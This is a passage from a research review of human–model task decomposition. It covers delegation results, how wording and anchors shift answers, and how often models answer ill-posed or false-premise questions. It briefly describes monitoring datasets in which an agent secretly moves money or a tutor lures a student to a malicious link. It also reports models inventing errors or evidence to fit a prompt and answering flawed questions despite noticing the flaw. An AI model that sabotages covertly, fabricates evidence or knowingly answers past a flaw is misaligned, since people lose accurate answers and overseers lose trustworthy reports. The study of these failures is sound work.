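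The SHADE-Arena results are weaker evidence for combining the two kinds of worker than they appear. People were right and the model wrong on 21.9% of the items, which makes the dataset look like the best place to combine them, but the questions were yes-or-no, so one of the two had to be right whenever they disagreed. People scored 42.2% on SHADE-Arena and the model 57.8%. About two thirds of the records in the full dataset were deceptive, so a worker who always answered "suspicious" would probably have beaten both. Hidden Agenda was the only dataset where people scored higher than the model, by 50 items to 49.

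The test fails to meet several conditions for a fair comparison. Participants completed about 18 items in 53 minutes, or three minutes each, and some items included a whole story to read. Their 61.1% on QuALITY, against the model's 80.6%, therefore measures hurried reading. They could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the human answers may be partly a model's. It is unclear whether GPT-5-mini could search. One passage in the write-up describes it as relying on what it had learned in training, but its 98.3% on obscure facts suggests otherwise. In GPQA, the right answer was always the first option, and people chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% in other datasets.

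The researchers then tried to combine the model and human workers by sending questions to people when the model's stated confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. Choosing perfectly between the model's and the people's answers would have given 77.8%. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to when people were needed (a later section discusses why). Of the 85 items that people got right and the model got wrong, only 9 were sent to people.

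Another 46 people answered low-confidence questions after seeing the model's two most likely answers. On the 122 such questions in the test set, they were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model. Most of the improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

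### Giving people some of the subtasks

The part of the experiment closest to a decomposition tree used the same low-confidence items and 59 new participants. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered every one, and gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. A participant had to answer any subtask with a confidence below 0.8 and could comment on the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined the results into a root answer. Each question produced 8.86 subtasks on average, and 20% of them went to people.

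The table counts the items each method got right. For people alone and for delegation, a majority vote decided the result. Only the last column includes items from pilot rounds.

| Dataset | Items | People alone | Model alone | Delegation | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
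| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

Overall, delegation did worse than either worker alone. Results improved when a router chose between the delegated answer and the model's own. This approach beat both workers when each person's answers were counted separately, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant when people's answers were combined by majority vote. The model's scores are lower than they would be on ordinary questions because the researchers selected items on which its confidence was low. On FACTS Search, its score fell from 86.7% on the full test set to 30% on the selected items.

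On QuALITY, delegation scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone. The researchers suggest that decomposition helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5-mini did nearly all the work, since people answered only about one of the roughly 200 subtasks. In the table, delegation got 10 of the 16 items right, exactly as many as the model got without any subtasks. The 25-point gain is therefore the model's existing lead over people, and neither the subtasks nor the participants need have added anything.

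FACTS Search suits shared work better. Its questions divide into separate lookups, the model was often unsure of one of them, and people could search for the missing fact. Delegation got only two more items right than people alone and five more than the model alone. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam, about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and about textiles, also came on questions that people could break into searches.

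The write-up gives two accounts of whether participants saw the model's answers. Its analysis says that they answered subtasks without viewing model answers, but its description of the interface says that each subtask came with the model's answer and confidence. These can both be true if the first statement is about the model's answer to the whole question. That reading fits the interface best, and it means participants saw the model's child answers but not its root answer. The people shown two likely answers did see candidate root answers.

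The researchers found no sign that delegation made people rely too much on the model, and they attributed this to participants not seeing its answers directly. But participants did see its answers to the subtasks and could have followed a wrong one, which weakens the conclusion. The root answer would not reveal such an error, because GPT-5-mini wrote that answer itself, mostly from subtasks that no person had answered.

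Delegation got none of the 17 deception items right. Guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the root answers probably failed to address the question. GPT-5-mini split a conversation in which a tutor was trying to make a student click a malicious link into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the lesson. It split a record of an agent secretly moving money into 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the subtasks was to check whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A careful worker given one about weeds would have stuck to that topic, so the fault lay in the decomposition.

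The reasoning puzzles had a similar problem. In some, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into logic but created no subtask for solving the puzzle. Most of the GPQA questions required several kinds of expert evidence at once, such as a molecule's spectrum and its symmetry. For some of these, the model answered every subtask itself with a confidence of at least 0.90 but still got the root answer wrong.

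The participants were not specialists, and experts might have answered more of the science questions correctly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents in 24 matches of a question-answering game, and the teams did better than either the experts or the agents alone. The experts missed a correct suggestion in 3.7% of cases and followed a misleading one in 1.5%. They also decided when to hand a question to an agent, whereas in the delegation experiment GPT-5-mini decided when to ask a person. Since the tasks and the agents also differed, the better result may not be due to expertise.

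Even with experts, the delegation experiment could not have shown whether people or models work better at a node. GPT-5-mini wrote all the subtasks, answered those it was confident about, and did all the recomposition. People had to answer only the subtasks that were hard for the model, and they could see its attempts. A direct comparison would give every subtask to both people and models separately and score each answer before the answers are combined.

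## How the wording of a subquestion changes the answer

In the delegation experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote each subtask, and people had to answer in the terms it used. Every tree works somewhat like this, because the worker at a child node has little to go on besides the words the worker at the parent node chose.

Four kinds of change to a question can alter the answer. A change of format keeps the words but alters the layout, such as the punctuation or the order of the answer options. A paraphrase asks the same thing in other words, such as "What happened to waiting times?" instead of "How did waits change?" Leading wording suggests an answer, as in "By how much did waits fall?" (If waits did not fall, the question also assumes something false, which the next section covers.) An anchor is a number in the question that shifts a numerical answer closer to it, as in "Was the average wait more or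 less than 60 days, and what was it?"

### Counting the answers that flip

The flip rate is the share of subquestions whose answer changes when someone rewords them without changing their meaning. Suppose a researcher has 50 subquestions about Hospital A and asks a model each one in two wordings. If nine answers change, the flip rate is 18%. But a model's answers vary between runs, so some would have changed anyway. If five of the 50 change when the researcher repeats the same wording, the baseline is 10%, and the rewording accounts for only eight percentage points:

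effect of wording = flip rate between wordings − flip rate with the same wording twice

For numerical answers, the researcher also has to decide what counts as a change. Answers of 31 days and 31.2 days should probably count as the same.

Much of the disagreement between answers to differently worded questions can also appear when the same question is repeated. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers reached different conclusions 28.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers differed 23.8% of the time, so the wording added about four points. Both figures include mistakes by another model that classified the conclusions.

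Rewording questions can change which ones a model gets right with little effect on its accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put test questions into 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across the templates. But when people checked its answers to 50 of the questions, they found seven questions that it answered correctly in some templates and incorrectly in others. Across samples from six datasets, 27% of questions changed in this way at least once.

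Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates hardly matter. That is reasonable for comparing models on a benchmark, where only the total counts. But a tree depends on the answers to particular subquestions, so 27% is a lot. The rate between any two templates would be lower, though, because each question had 12 chances to change.

Researchers can't measure a person's flip rate the way they measure a model's, because the person remembers the first wording. Instead, they usually give each wording to a different random half of a group and compare the averages. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in those averages, so human wording effects and model flip rates are not directly comparable.

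### Format, and what the scoring adds

Models' reputation for fragility owes much to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). They varied only formatting details, such as spacing, separators, capital letters and the numbering of options, on 53 tasks. With ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. The largest gap was 76 points, for a version of Meta's LLaMA-2. A format that suited one model often did not suit another.

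Sclar and colleagues scored most of these results by checking which of the permitted answers the model gave the highest probability, rather than by reading what it wrote. This can penalise a model that would have put the right answer in another form. Hua and colleagues found that, under this kind of scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across their templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The half-point figure comes from letting the model write its answer and having a second model judge whether the meaning was correct. Human annotators mostly agreed with the second model's judgements.

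So a good part of the early evidence on format probably reflects the scoring, though Hua and colleagues tested newer models and did not rerun the 2023 tasks. Their templates also changed the instructions around a question but not the question itself, so their results provide little evidence about paraphrasing a subquestion.

A strict answer format can cause failures inside a tree as well as errors in scoring. If the program that passes answers upwards accepts only a number followed by "days", it will lose a child answer of "about a month", even though a person or model would have understood it.

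### Questions that suggest an answer

Leading wording has a larger effect than format, at least in the small models that researchers have tested. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked models about fixed cases in law, medicine and finance. In one case, a customer wanted to sue a chain whose local shop had closed, which legal experts classed as a question about courts. The researchers worded the questions about each case to suggest either the right category or a wrong one, and kept the same four answer options. The table gives the smallest and largest model they tested in each family.

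| Model | Accuracy when the question suggests the right answer | Accuracy when it suggests a wrong answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
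| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. In every family, the larger model followed the suggestion less. All of these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026 and had to answer without reasoning first, so the table is a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would behave.

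In *FramingQA*, no model answered every yes-or-no version of even one case correctly. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each case had about 63 versions and average accuracy was only 52% to 61%, close to guessing. Some versions were also awkward, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", where "No" could mean either that it is a courts question or that it isn't. Kim and colleagues did not test people, who might have had trouble with the same questions.

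More capable models seem to change their answers much less with wording when they have the evidence in front of them. In the trial summaries of Yun and colleagues, positive and negative wording made a difference of 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points in conversations where the user pressed the same view for several turns. A node that receives one question and a fixed set of records is more like the single-question case.

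People also follow leading questions. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, students watched films of car accidents and estimated the cars' speed. Students asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other estimated about 41 miles per hour on average, compared with about 32 for those whose question used "contacted". A single word can change answers to opinion surveys too. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, but in American surveys of the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that roughly 20 percentage points more people would "not allow" speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them.

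### Numbers in the question

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in people in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65.

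Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured the same pull in models with an index:

anchoring index = ln(answer after high anchor ÷ answer after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the answer moved in full proportion to it. If a worker at Hospital A estimates 28 days when shown the number 20 and 35 days when shown 60, the index is ln(1.25) ÷ ln(3), or about 0.20. The wheel of fortune medians give an index of about 0.31.

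Jhang asked models for 50 facts and introduced each anchor as the output of an unrelated random number generator. The index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, but only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. It was also small for GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On this test, an irrelevant number swayed these last three models less than the wheel swayed people.

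A worker who knows a fact does not need to estimate it, and Jhang dropped its planned anchoring tests because GPT-6.1 so often knew the answers to trial questions. Anchors do change the answers to subquestions that call for judgment. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used management scenarios in which the answer was a point on a scale. An anchor moved the answers of all seven models, including GPT-5.1, by about a sixth of the scale's length on average. More reasoning did not reduce the effect, although some of the models reasoned only briefly.

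Confidence may explain part of the contrast. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when they are accurate, while models that are confidently wrong resist them. A child model that can calculate the average wait from complete records should therefore be fairly safe from anchoring, but it is more at risk when half the records are missing and it has to estimate.

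A number that looks like part of the instructions has a much stronger effect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. In some prompts, Yang told the models that the passage had "exactly" two more errors than it really had, and in others, two fewer. Four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number, which was four above the lower one. In one passage, GPT-4o reached the number it had been given by inventing five errors, four of them spaces that did not exist. The number hardly affected two Gemini models, but they found too few errors whichever prompt they were given.

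Yang points out that these models may simply have been following instructions. Whether they were makes little difference to the answer a parent node receives. If the root worker asks for "the three other changes at the hospital", she may get three regardless of how many there were.

### Where people are more sensitive

Changes in wording affect people and models differently. Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues gave nine models survey questions with wording changes known to shift people's answers, and the models generally did not reproduce the human pattern. Some also changed their answers when the questions were altered in ways that made no significant difference to people, such as adding typos. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results describe an older generation.

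People tend to avoid risk when a choice is presented as a possible gain and accept it when the same choice is presented as a possible loss. All seven of Kraishan's newer models shifted in the opposite direction. The size of this effect is uncertain because it was tested with five scenarios, but a designer who corrected a model's answers for the usual human bias would have made them worse.

Whether people or models are more sensitive to wording therefore depends on the kind of wording. People appear more sensitive than models to an irrelevant number when the question has a factual answer that a current model knows. They also respond to emotionally loaded words in ways that the older models often did not. Models have been more sensitive to layout and typing errors, and leading wording very easily changes small models' answers. Apart from the survey experiment, these conclusions compare people's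 and models' answers to different questions, often asked decades apart.

Vague instructions cause problems for both language models and human workers. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) sorts the problems crowd workers meet into unclear inputs, unclear steps and unclear outputs. For example, "When was the Harry Potter movie released?" does not specify which film, which country or which date format. Workers who can't get clarification choose the reading that seems sensible to them, which may not be what the requester meant. Rewording a vague question like this makes it a different question, so a changed answer does not count as a flip.

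### Who writes the question

Wording matters more in a tree because the person or model who writes a subquestion knows why it is being asked and doesn't read it as the child will. At Hospital A, the root question is whether the rule shortened waits, so the parent can easily write "By how much did waits fall?", which assumes that they fell. A model parent also can't easily check its own wording. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), models can write variations of a prompt but can't tell which will work best.

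Many trees also use one template at every node, so any flaw in the template is repeated throughout the tree. Suppose the template opens with "The target is 30 days" and both child nodes must estimate an average from incomplete records. If each estimate shifts a fifth of the way towards 30, true averages of 40 and 31 days are reported as 38 and 30.8, and the fall appears to be 7.2 days instead of 9. A later section covers such shared errors.

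When a child's answer is wrong, it is often unclear whether the parent worded the subquestion badly or the child misread it. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two causes. One model turned an arithmetic expression, such as A × (B − C), into a word problem without mathematical symbols. Another model tried to recover the expression from the problem, and a program checked whether the two expressions were equivalent. Each of 16 models wrote problems for 2,450 expressions and read the problems that all 16 had written. The researchers blamed the writer of a problem if none of the 16 readers recovered its expression, and otherwise blamed the readers who had failed.

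By this rule, at least 73.6% of failures came from the writing. The figure depends heavily on which models took part, and 12 of the 16 were open models, many of them small. When a frontier model such as GPT-5 wrote the problem, 60% to 97% of the failures came from the reading. That range may be too high, because an ambiguous problem counts as well written if even one reader happens to choose the intended meaning.

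Which model wrote and which read made a large difference. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and the much weaker Gemma 3 27B read, they preserved 64.8% of the expressions, compared with only 4.4% when they switched roles. A designer with one strong model and several weak ones should therefore have the strong one write the subquestions. The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, preserved 92.9%.

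Suau and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and banned symbols that a real parent could use, so models should do better on ordinary subquestions. The study did not include people, but its method would work with them. Several people could read the same subquestion and say what they took it to mean. If they all misread it, the question's wording would almost certainly be at fault.

### Repairs

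Neutral wording is the simplest fix, but how much it helps depends on the model. In *FramingQA*, every model scored between 55% and 62% on neutral multiple-choice questions. Replacing a question that suggested a wrong answer with a neutral one would have raised Mistral 7B's score by at least 27 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by at most one. Neutral wording also gives up the improvement from suggesting the right answer, but a parent that reliably knew the right answer would not need to ask the subquestion.

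Removing a number from the question stops it from distorting the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. When Yang's prompts gave no count, GPT-5.4 still reported 7.3 too many errors on average. If the number has to stay, asking the model to restate every number in the question before it answers may help. In Kraishan's results, this reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Asking for five weighted estimates in one reply is less dependable. In Jhang's test, it cut the anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

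A parent can also ask a question in several paraphrases and take a majority vote (a paraphrase ensemble). In Hua and colleagues' results, 73% of questions got right answers in all 12 templates or wrong answers in all 12, so a vote could have changed the outcome for at most 27%, and not always for the better. Paraphrases may be more useful for detecting unreliable answers. If "Did waits rise?" and "Did waits fall?" both get a yes, the parent can't rely on either answer.

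Structured notation helps when a subquestion has parts that depend on one another. In the expression-passing study, mid-sized Qwen3 models recovered 85% to 88% of expressions from a formal notation, 18 to 20 percentage points more than from the best word problems. The smallest models gained little, because they were not fluent in the notation.

If a subquestion quotes its parent question, the worker answering it can see what the answer is for, which should help with a vague word such as "wait". This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about cases like this one, not on a measured gain. Quoting the parent question also loosens the context limit and can bring back a slant that the parent had removed, since "Did the new booking rule shorten waits at Hospital A?" is itself a leading question.

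Manam and Quinn let the worker resolve vague instructions instead. A worker who finds an instruction unclear asks the requester a question and proposes an answer, or edits the instruction directly. She then waits up to three minutes for a reply or continues with her best guess. They report better results than with the original instructions alone. A model at a node could similarly return its interpretation with its answer, such as "31 days, counted from booking". The parent would then detect the mismatch before subtracting one average from the other.

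## Subquestions that are ill-posed or rest on a false premise

Some subquestions have no single correct answer as asked, and the most useful reply is to say so. Researchers call this abstention, whether the worker declines to answer or explains what is wrong with the question. If the worker answers anyway, the parent gets a reply that looks like any other child answer.

### Four kinds of bad subquestion

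| Problem | Subquestion about Hospital A | What is wrong | What the parent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | "How many patients had the second clinic seen when it closed?" | The clinic is still open | Drop the false belief and ask again |
| Missing information | "How long did patients over 65 wait?" | The records do not list ages | Find other records |
| Ambiguous reference | "Did it shorten waits?" | "It" could be the booking rule or the clinic | Name the one it means |
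| No determinate answer | "What is a fair wait?" | No record can settle it | Ask something else, such as the official target |

For mathematical problems, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give an exact definition of missing information. Let F(P, Q) be the set of valid answers to question Q given the facts P. Removing one fact, Pᵢ, makes the problem unsolvable in their sense when:

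|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1

"What is the value of ln(a + b)?" is an example if nothing says what a and b are.

Subquestions can be ill-posed or rest on a false premise because the parent writes them before anyone has looked at the evidence. For example, a root worker might ask about patients over 65 because she assumes that the records list ages. A child's wrong answer can also become a false premise. If one child mistakenly reports that a clinic closed, the parent's next subquestion may take the closure for granted.

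The child can often catch these mistakes, since it has the records. Ambiguity is harder to catch, because the context limit may keep the child from seeing the other possible meanings. A child whose material mentions only the clinic will take "it" to mean the clinic and not notice that the question is ambiguous.

How often this happens in trees is uncertain. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% rested on a false premise. Earlier estimates for other collections of natural questions were 21% and 25%. The people who asked those questions knew their own goal and often something about the subject, so the share in a tree could well be higher.

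### How often models answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test, with 20 models answering questions from 20 datasets. More than 35,000 of the questions were ones a model should not answer directly. These covered all four kinds in the table and questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. The main measure was recall, the share of questions a model should not have answered directly on which it abstained.

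Two of the reasoning models were built from ordinary models that were also in the test, which allows a fairly clean comparison.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Accuracy on sound questions | Recall on bad questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, built from Qwen 2.5 | Yes | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from Llama 3.3 | Yes | 81% | 46% |
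| GPT-4o | No | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | Yes | 80% | 66% |

In the two matched pairs, training a model to reason cut recall by 28 and 20 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the test. The researchers capped the reasoning at 4,000 tokens and then made the model give its final answer. For s1.1, they did this by inserting the words "Final Answer", which do little to encourage an objection. OpenAI's o1 abstained nearly as often as GPT-4o, so reasoning models are not necessarily bad at abstaining.

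Fan and colleagues found that models object to a flawed question much less often when the flaw is well hidden. They first attached the question from one school mathematics problem to the text of another, so that a story about cookies ended by asking how many pencils someone had. GPT-4o objected to 96% of these, o1 to 99% and DeepSeek R1 to 84%. When they instead removed one number from an otherwise sensible problem, the rates fell to 47%, 56% and 17%. The flaws in a parent's subquestions are probably more like a missing number than a mismatched question.

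DeepSeek R1 also wrote more when a number was missing, averaging 3,246 tokens compared with 1,226 for the intact problems. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

### False premises in newer models

All of those models date from early 2025 or before. Reasoning has the opposite effect on how slightly newer models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handle false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models on about 13,000 claims, once with reasoning turned up and once with it turned down or off. Every model contradicted more of the false claims with reasoning turned up. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 69% to 74%, and GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, rose from 45% to 58%. The models still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged with reasoning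 turned up.

These results don't necessarily conflict with AbstentionBench. A model can reject a false claim by recalling the true fact, and reasoning gives it more chance to do so. When information is missing, there is no fact to recall, and the model has to abstain. Sathyanathan and colleagues also included partly true claims, for which the right response was to take neither side. Reasoning lowered accuracy on these claims in four of the six models, with GPT-OSS 20B falling from 26% to 8%.

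Web access does not solve the problem either. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested chatbots that could search for the day's news (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Accuracy was 88% to 96% on sound questions but 19% to 70% when the researchers altered a detail. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

Models of similar general ability differ widely in how often they object to nonsensical questions. BullshitBench has 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Arena, which ranks AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of the questions, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More reasoning often made models object less. *BullshitBench v2*, posted by the benchmark's author, Peter Gostev,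 under the name petergpt, later recorded 34% for the chat version of GPT-5.5.

BullshitBench contains no sound questions, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three models that judge the answers. Anthropic's models score lower on the company's own test of false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of the false premises and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 rejected 57%. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) puts Opus 4.7 at 77%.

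Later models do not always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Those questions have answers, so this is only indirect evidence about how the models handle questions that are ill-posed or rest on a false premise.

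### Why models answer

The most common explanation is that training rewards models for answering. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with a known solution, where a program checks the final answer and an objection gets no reward. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stage that used problems with checkable answers lowered average recall from 67% to 66% in the larger model and from 53% to 51% in the smaller one. These drops are far too small to explain the gaps of 20 and 28 points between the matched pairs.

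An earlier training stage, in which the smaller Tülu model learned to imitate example answers, made it abstain far less often when information was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included few questions with missing information. The Claude results also point to training in this broader sense. On BullshitBench, the rate of clear objections rose from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6, a much larger gain than OpenAI or Google achieved over several generations.

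The answer format can also give the worker no way to object. In AbstentionBench, models almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions with the patient's details removed. The format may only partly explain this, since a general medical answer can seem plausible without those details. In a tree, if a program accepts only a number of days, a child has no valid way to report that the records contain no dates.

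A third explanation is that models defer to the asker. Sathyanathan and colleagues worded each claim at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. At the strongest level, models with reasoning failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim, and found invented evidence in about 12% of them, almost always after a request or demand for a piece of writing. "Summarise how the rule shortened waits" is therefore a riskier subquestion than "Did the rule shorten waits?", even if the child has the same records in both cases.

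Models often seem to detect the flaw but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of doubt in the reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. Fan and colleagues saw models identify the missing fact early, then revisit the question and guess what the user meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can to some extent recognize internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to express this.

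### Whether people do better

Fan and colleagues write that people are often immune to questions with missing premises, but they did not test this on people. A long line of experiments on false premises gives little support to that view. It began in 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Across four such questions, participants answered as if the question were sound 52.3% of the time, despite a warning that some questions might be flawed. Replacing Moses with Nixon removed the effect, so the false detail has to resemble the true one.

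Later studies reproduced this "Moses illusion" many times. In the experiments in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), each participant saw 20 flawed and 20 sound questions. The answer options always included either "can't say" or "This question can't be answered in this form", plus a separate "don't know".

| Participants | Flawed questions answered as if sound | Flawed questions flagged | Sound questions wrongly flagged |
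|---|---|---|---|
| 98 students | 49% | 39% | 11% |
| 200 Mechanical Turk workers | 53% | 32% | 2% |
| 613 students, most paid for correct answers | 42% | 45% | 11% |

The Mechanical Turk workers often made these errors even when they knew the relevant facts. They later answered questions such as who took the animals onto the Ark, and on the items where they knew the right name, they had missed the false one 52% of the time. Offering students money reduced the errors only slightly. Students who could earn up to €12 answered 7.8 of the 20 flawed questions as if they were sound, compared with 8.9 for students who earned nothing extra. The students offered money chose "don't know" more often but got no more questions right overall.

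Speckmann and Unkelbach also doubt that people spot the error and politely ignore it, because the correct option was on the screen every time. They favour the view that a close match between the question and something in memory is enough to trigger the stored answer. If that is right, people and models often fail for different reasons, since people don't notice the flaw, while a model may have detected it and answered anyway.

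Missing a false premise may do less harm in a tree than the illusion suggests. Someone who answers "two" has given the correct number for Noah, and the parent's mistake about the name may not matter. But if the root worker wrongly believes the clinic closed, the mistake could change her verdict on the booking rule.

People who notice a problem sometimes find their own way to report it, as when Turkomatic workers emailed the researchers. Others use a channel for questions if they have one, as some of Manam and Quinn's crowd workers did. These cases show that people will object, but they don't show how many flaws people missed.

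The claim that people are better than models at catching bad questions is unproven, and it looks doubtful for questions with false details. After an explicit warning, people flagged between a third and a half of the flawed questions. GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the bad questions in AbstentionBench, but those were different questions, many with more obvious flaws. Testing a model on the Moses questions would not resolve this, because its training data probably includes descriptions of the illusion.

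### What each mistake costs

Answering a bad subquestion usually does more harm than refusing a sound one, because nobody sees the mistake happen. If a child reports that the clinic "had seen 900 patients when it closed", that looks to the root worker like confirmation that the clinic closed. A refusal is visible, so the parent can reword the subquestion or ask someone else. Retrying may take seconds with a model, but a person in a live session may have moved on to another node.

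The chance of at least one false refusal grows with the number of sound subquestions in a tree. If each of N sound subquestions has an independent chance r of being falsely refused, that chance is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For 20 subquestions, the Mechanical Turk workers' rate of 2% gives a 33% chance, and the students' 11% gives 90%. Workers like those students would rarely finish a tree that stops whenever a child refuses.

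Whether a check for bad subquestions is worthwhile depends on how common they are. Let p be the share of subquestions that are bad, d the share of those that the check catches, and r the share of sound ones it wrongly rejects. If workers would otherwise answer everything, the check pays when:

p × d × (cost of answering a bad subquestion) > (1 − p) × r × (cost of refusing a sound one)

### Letting the worker refuse

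The easiest fix is to let workers reply that a subquestion can't be answered as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues described to models when to abstain and instructed them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, and precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, hardly fell.

Benchmarks contain so many bad questions that a model can have high precision on them and still be wrong in many of its refusals elsewhere. Suppose half the questions are bad, and a model refuses 70% of them with a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of its refusals are correct. It then also refuses about 3.7% of the sound questions. If only 13% of questions were bad, the same refusal rates would give a precision of 74%.

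A standing option to refuse seems to help people less. The first group of students in the table had that option and still answered 49% of flawed questions as if they were sound. Participants in an older study, who had to come up with "can't say" themselves, made that mistake 32% to 35% of the time. The people and questions differed, so the option may not have caused the higher rate, but there is no sign that it helped.

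### Checking the premises first

A more thorough fix is to list everything a subquestion takes for granted and check each item before answering. Wang and colleagues tested several such methods on four datasets. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also objected to more true ones. The checking step caused the problem. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's results, without reasoning, when the researchers gave it the correct list of premises.

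| Premises | Evidence | False premises rejected | True premises wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| About cancer | None | 93% | 67% |
| About cancer | Web search | 96% | 69% |
| Single facts from Wikidata | None | 92% | 26% |
| Single facts from Wikidata | Web search | 94% | 24% |

When the checkers had web search, turning on reasoning raised the rate of wrong rejections to 79% for the cancer premises but left it at 24% for single facts. Smaller open models mostly did worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they cannot prove.

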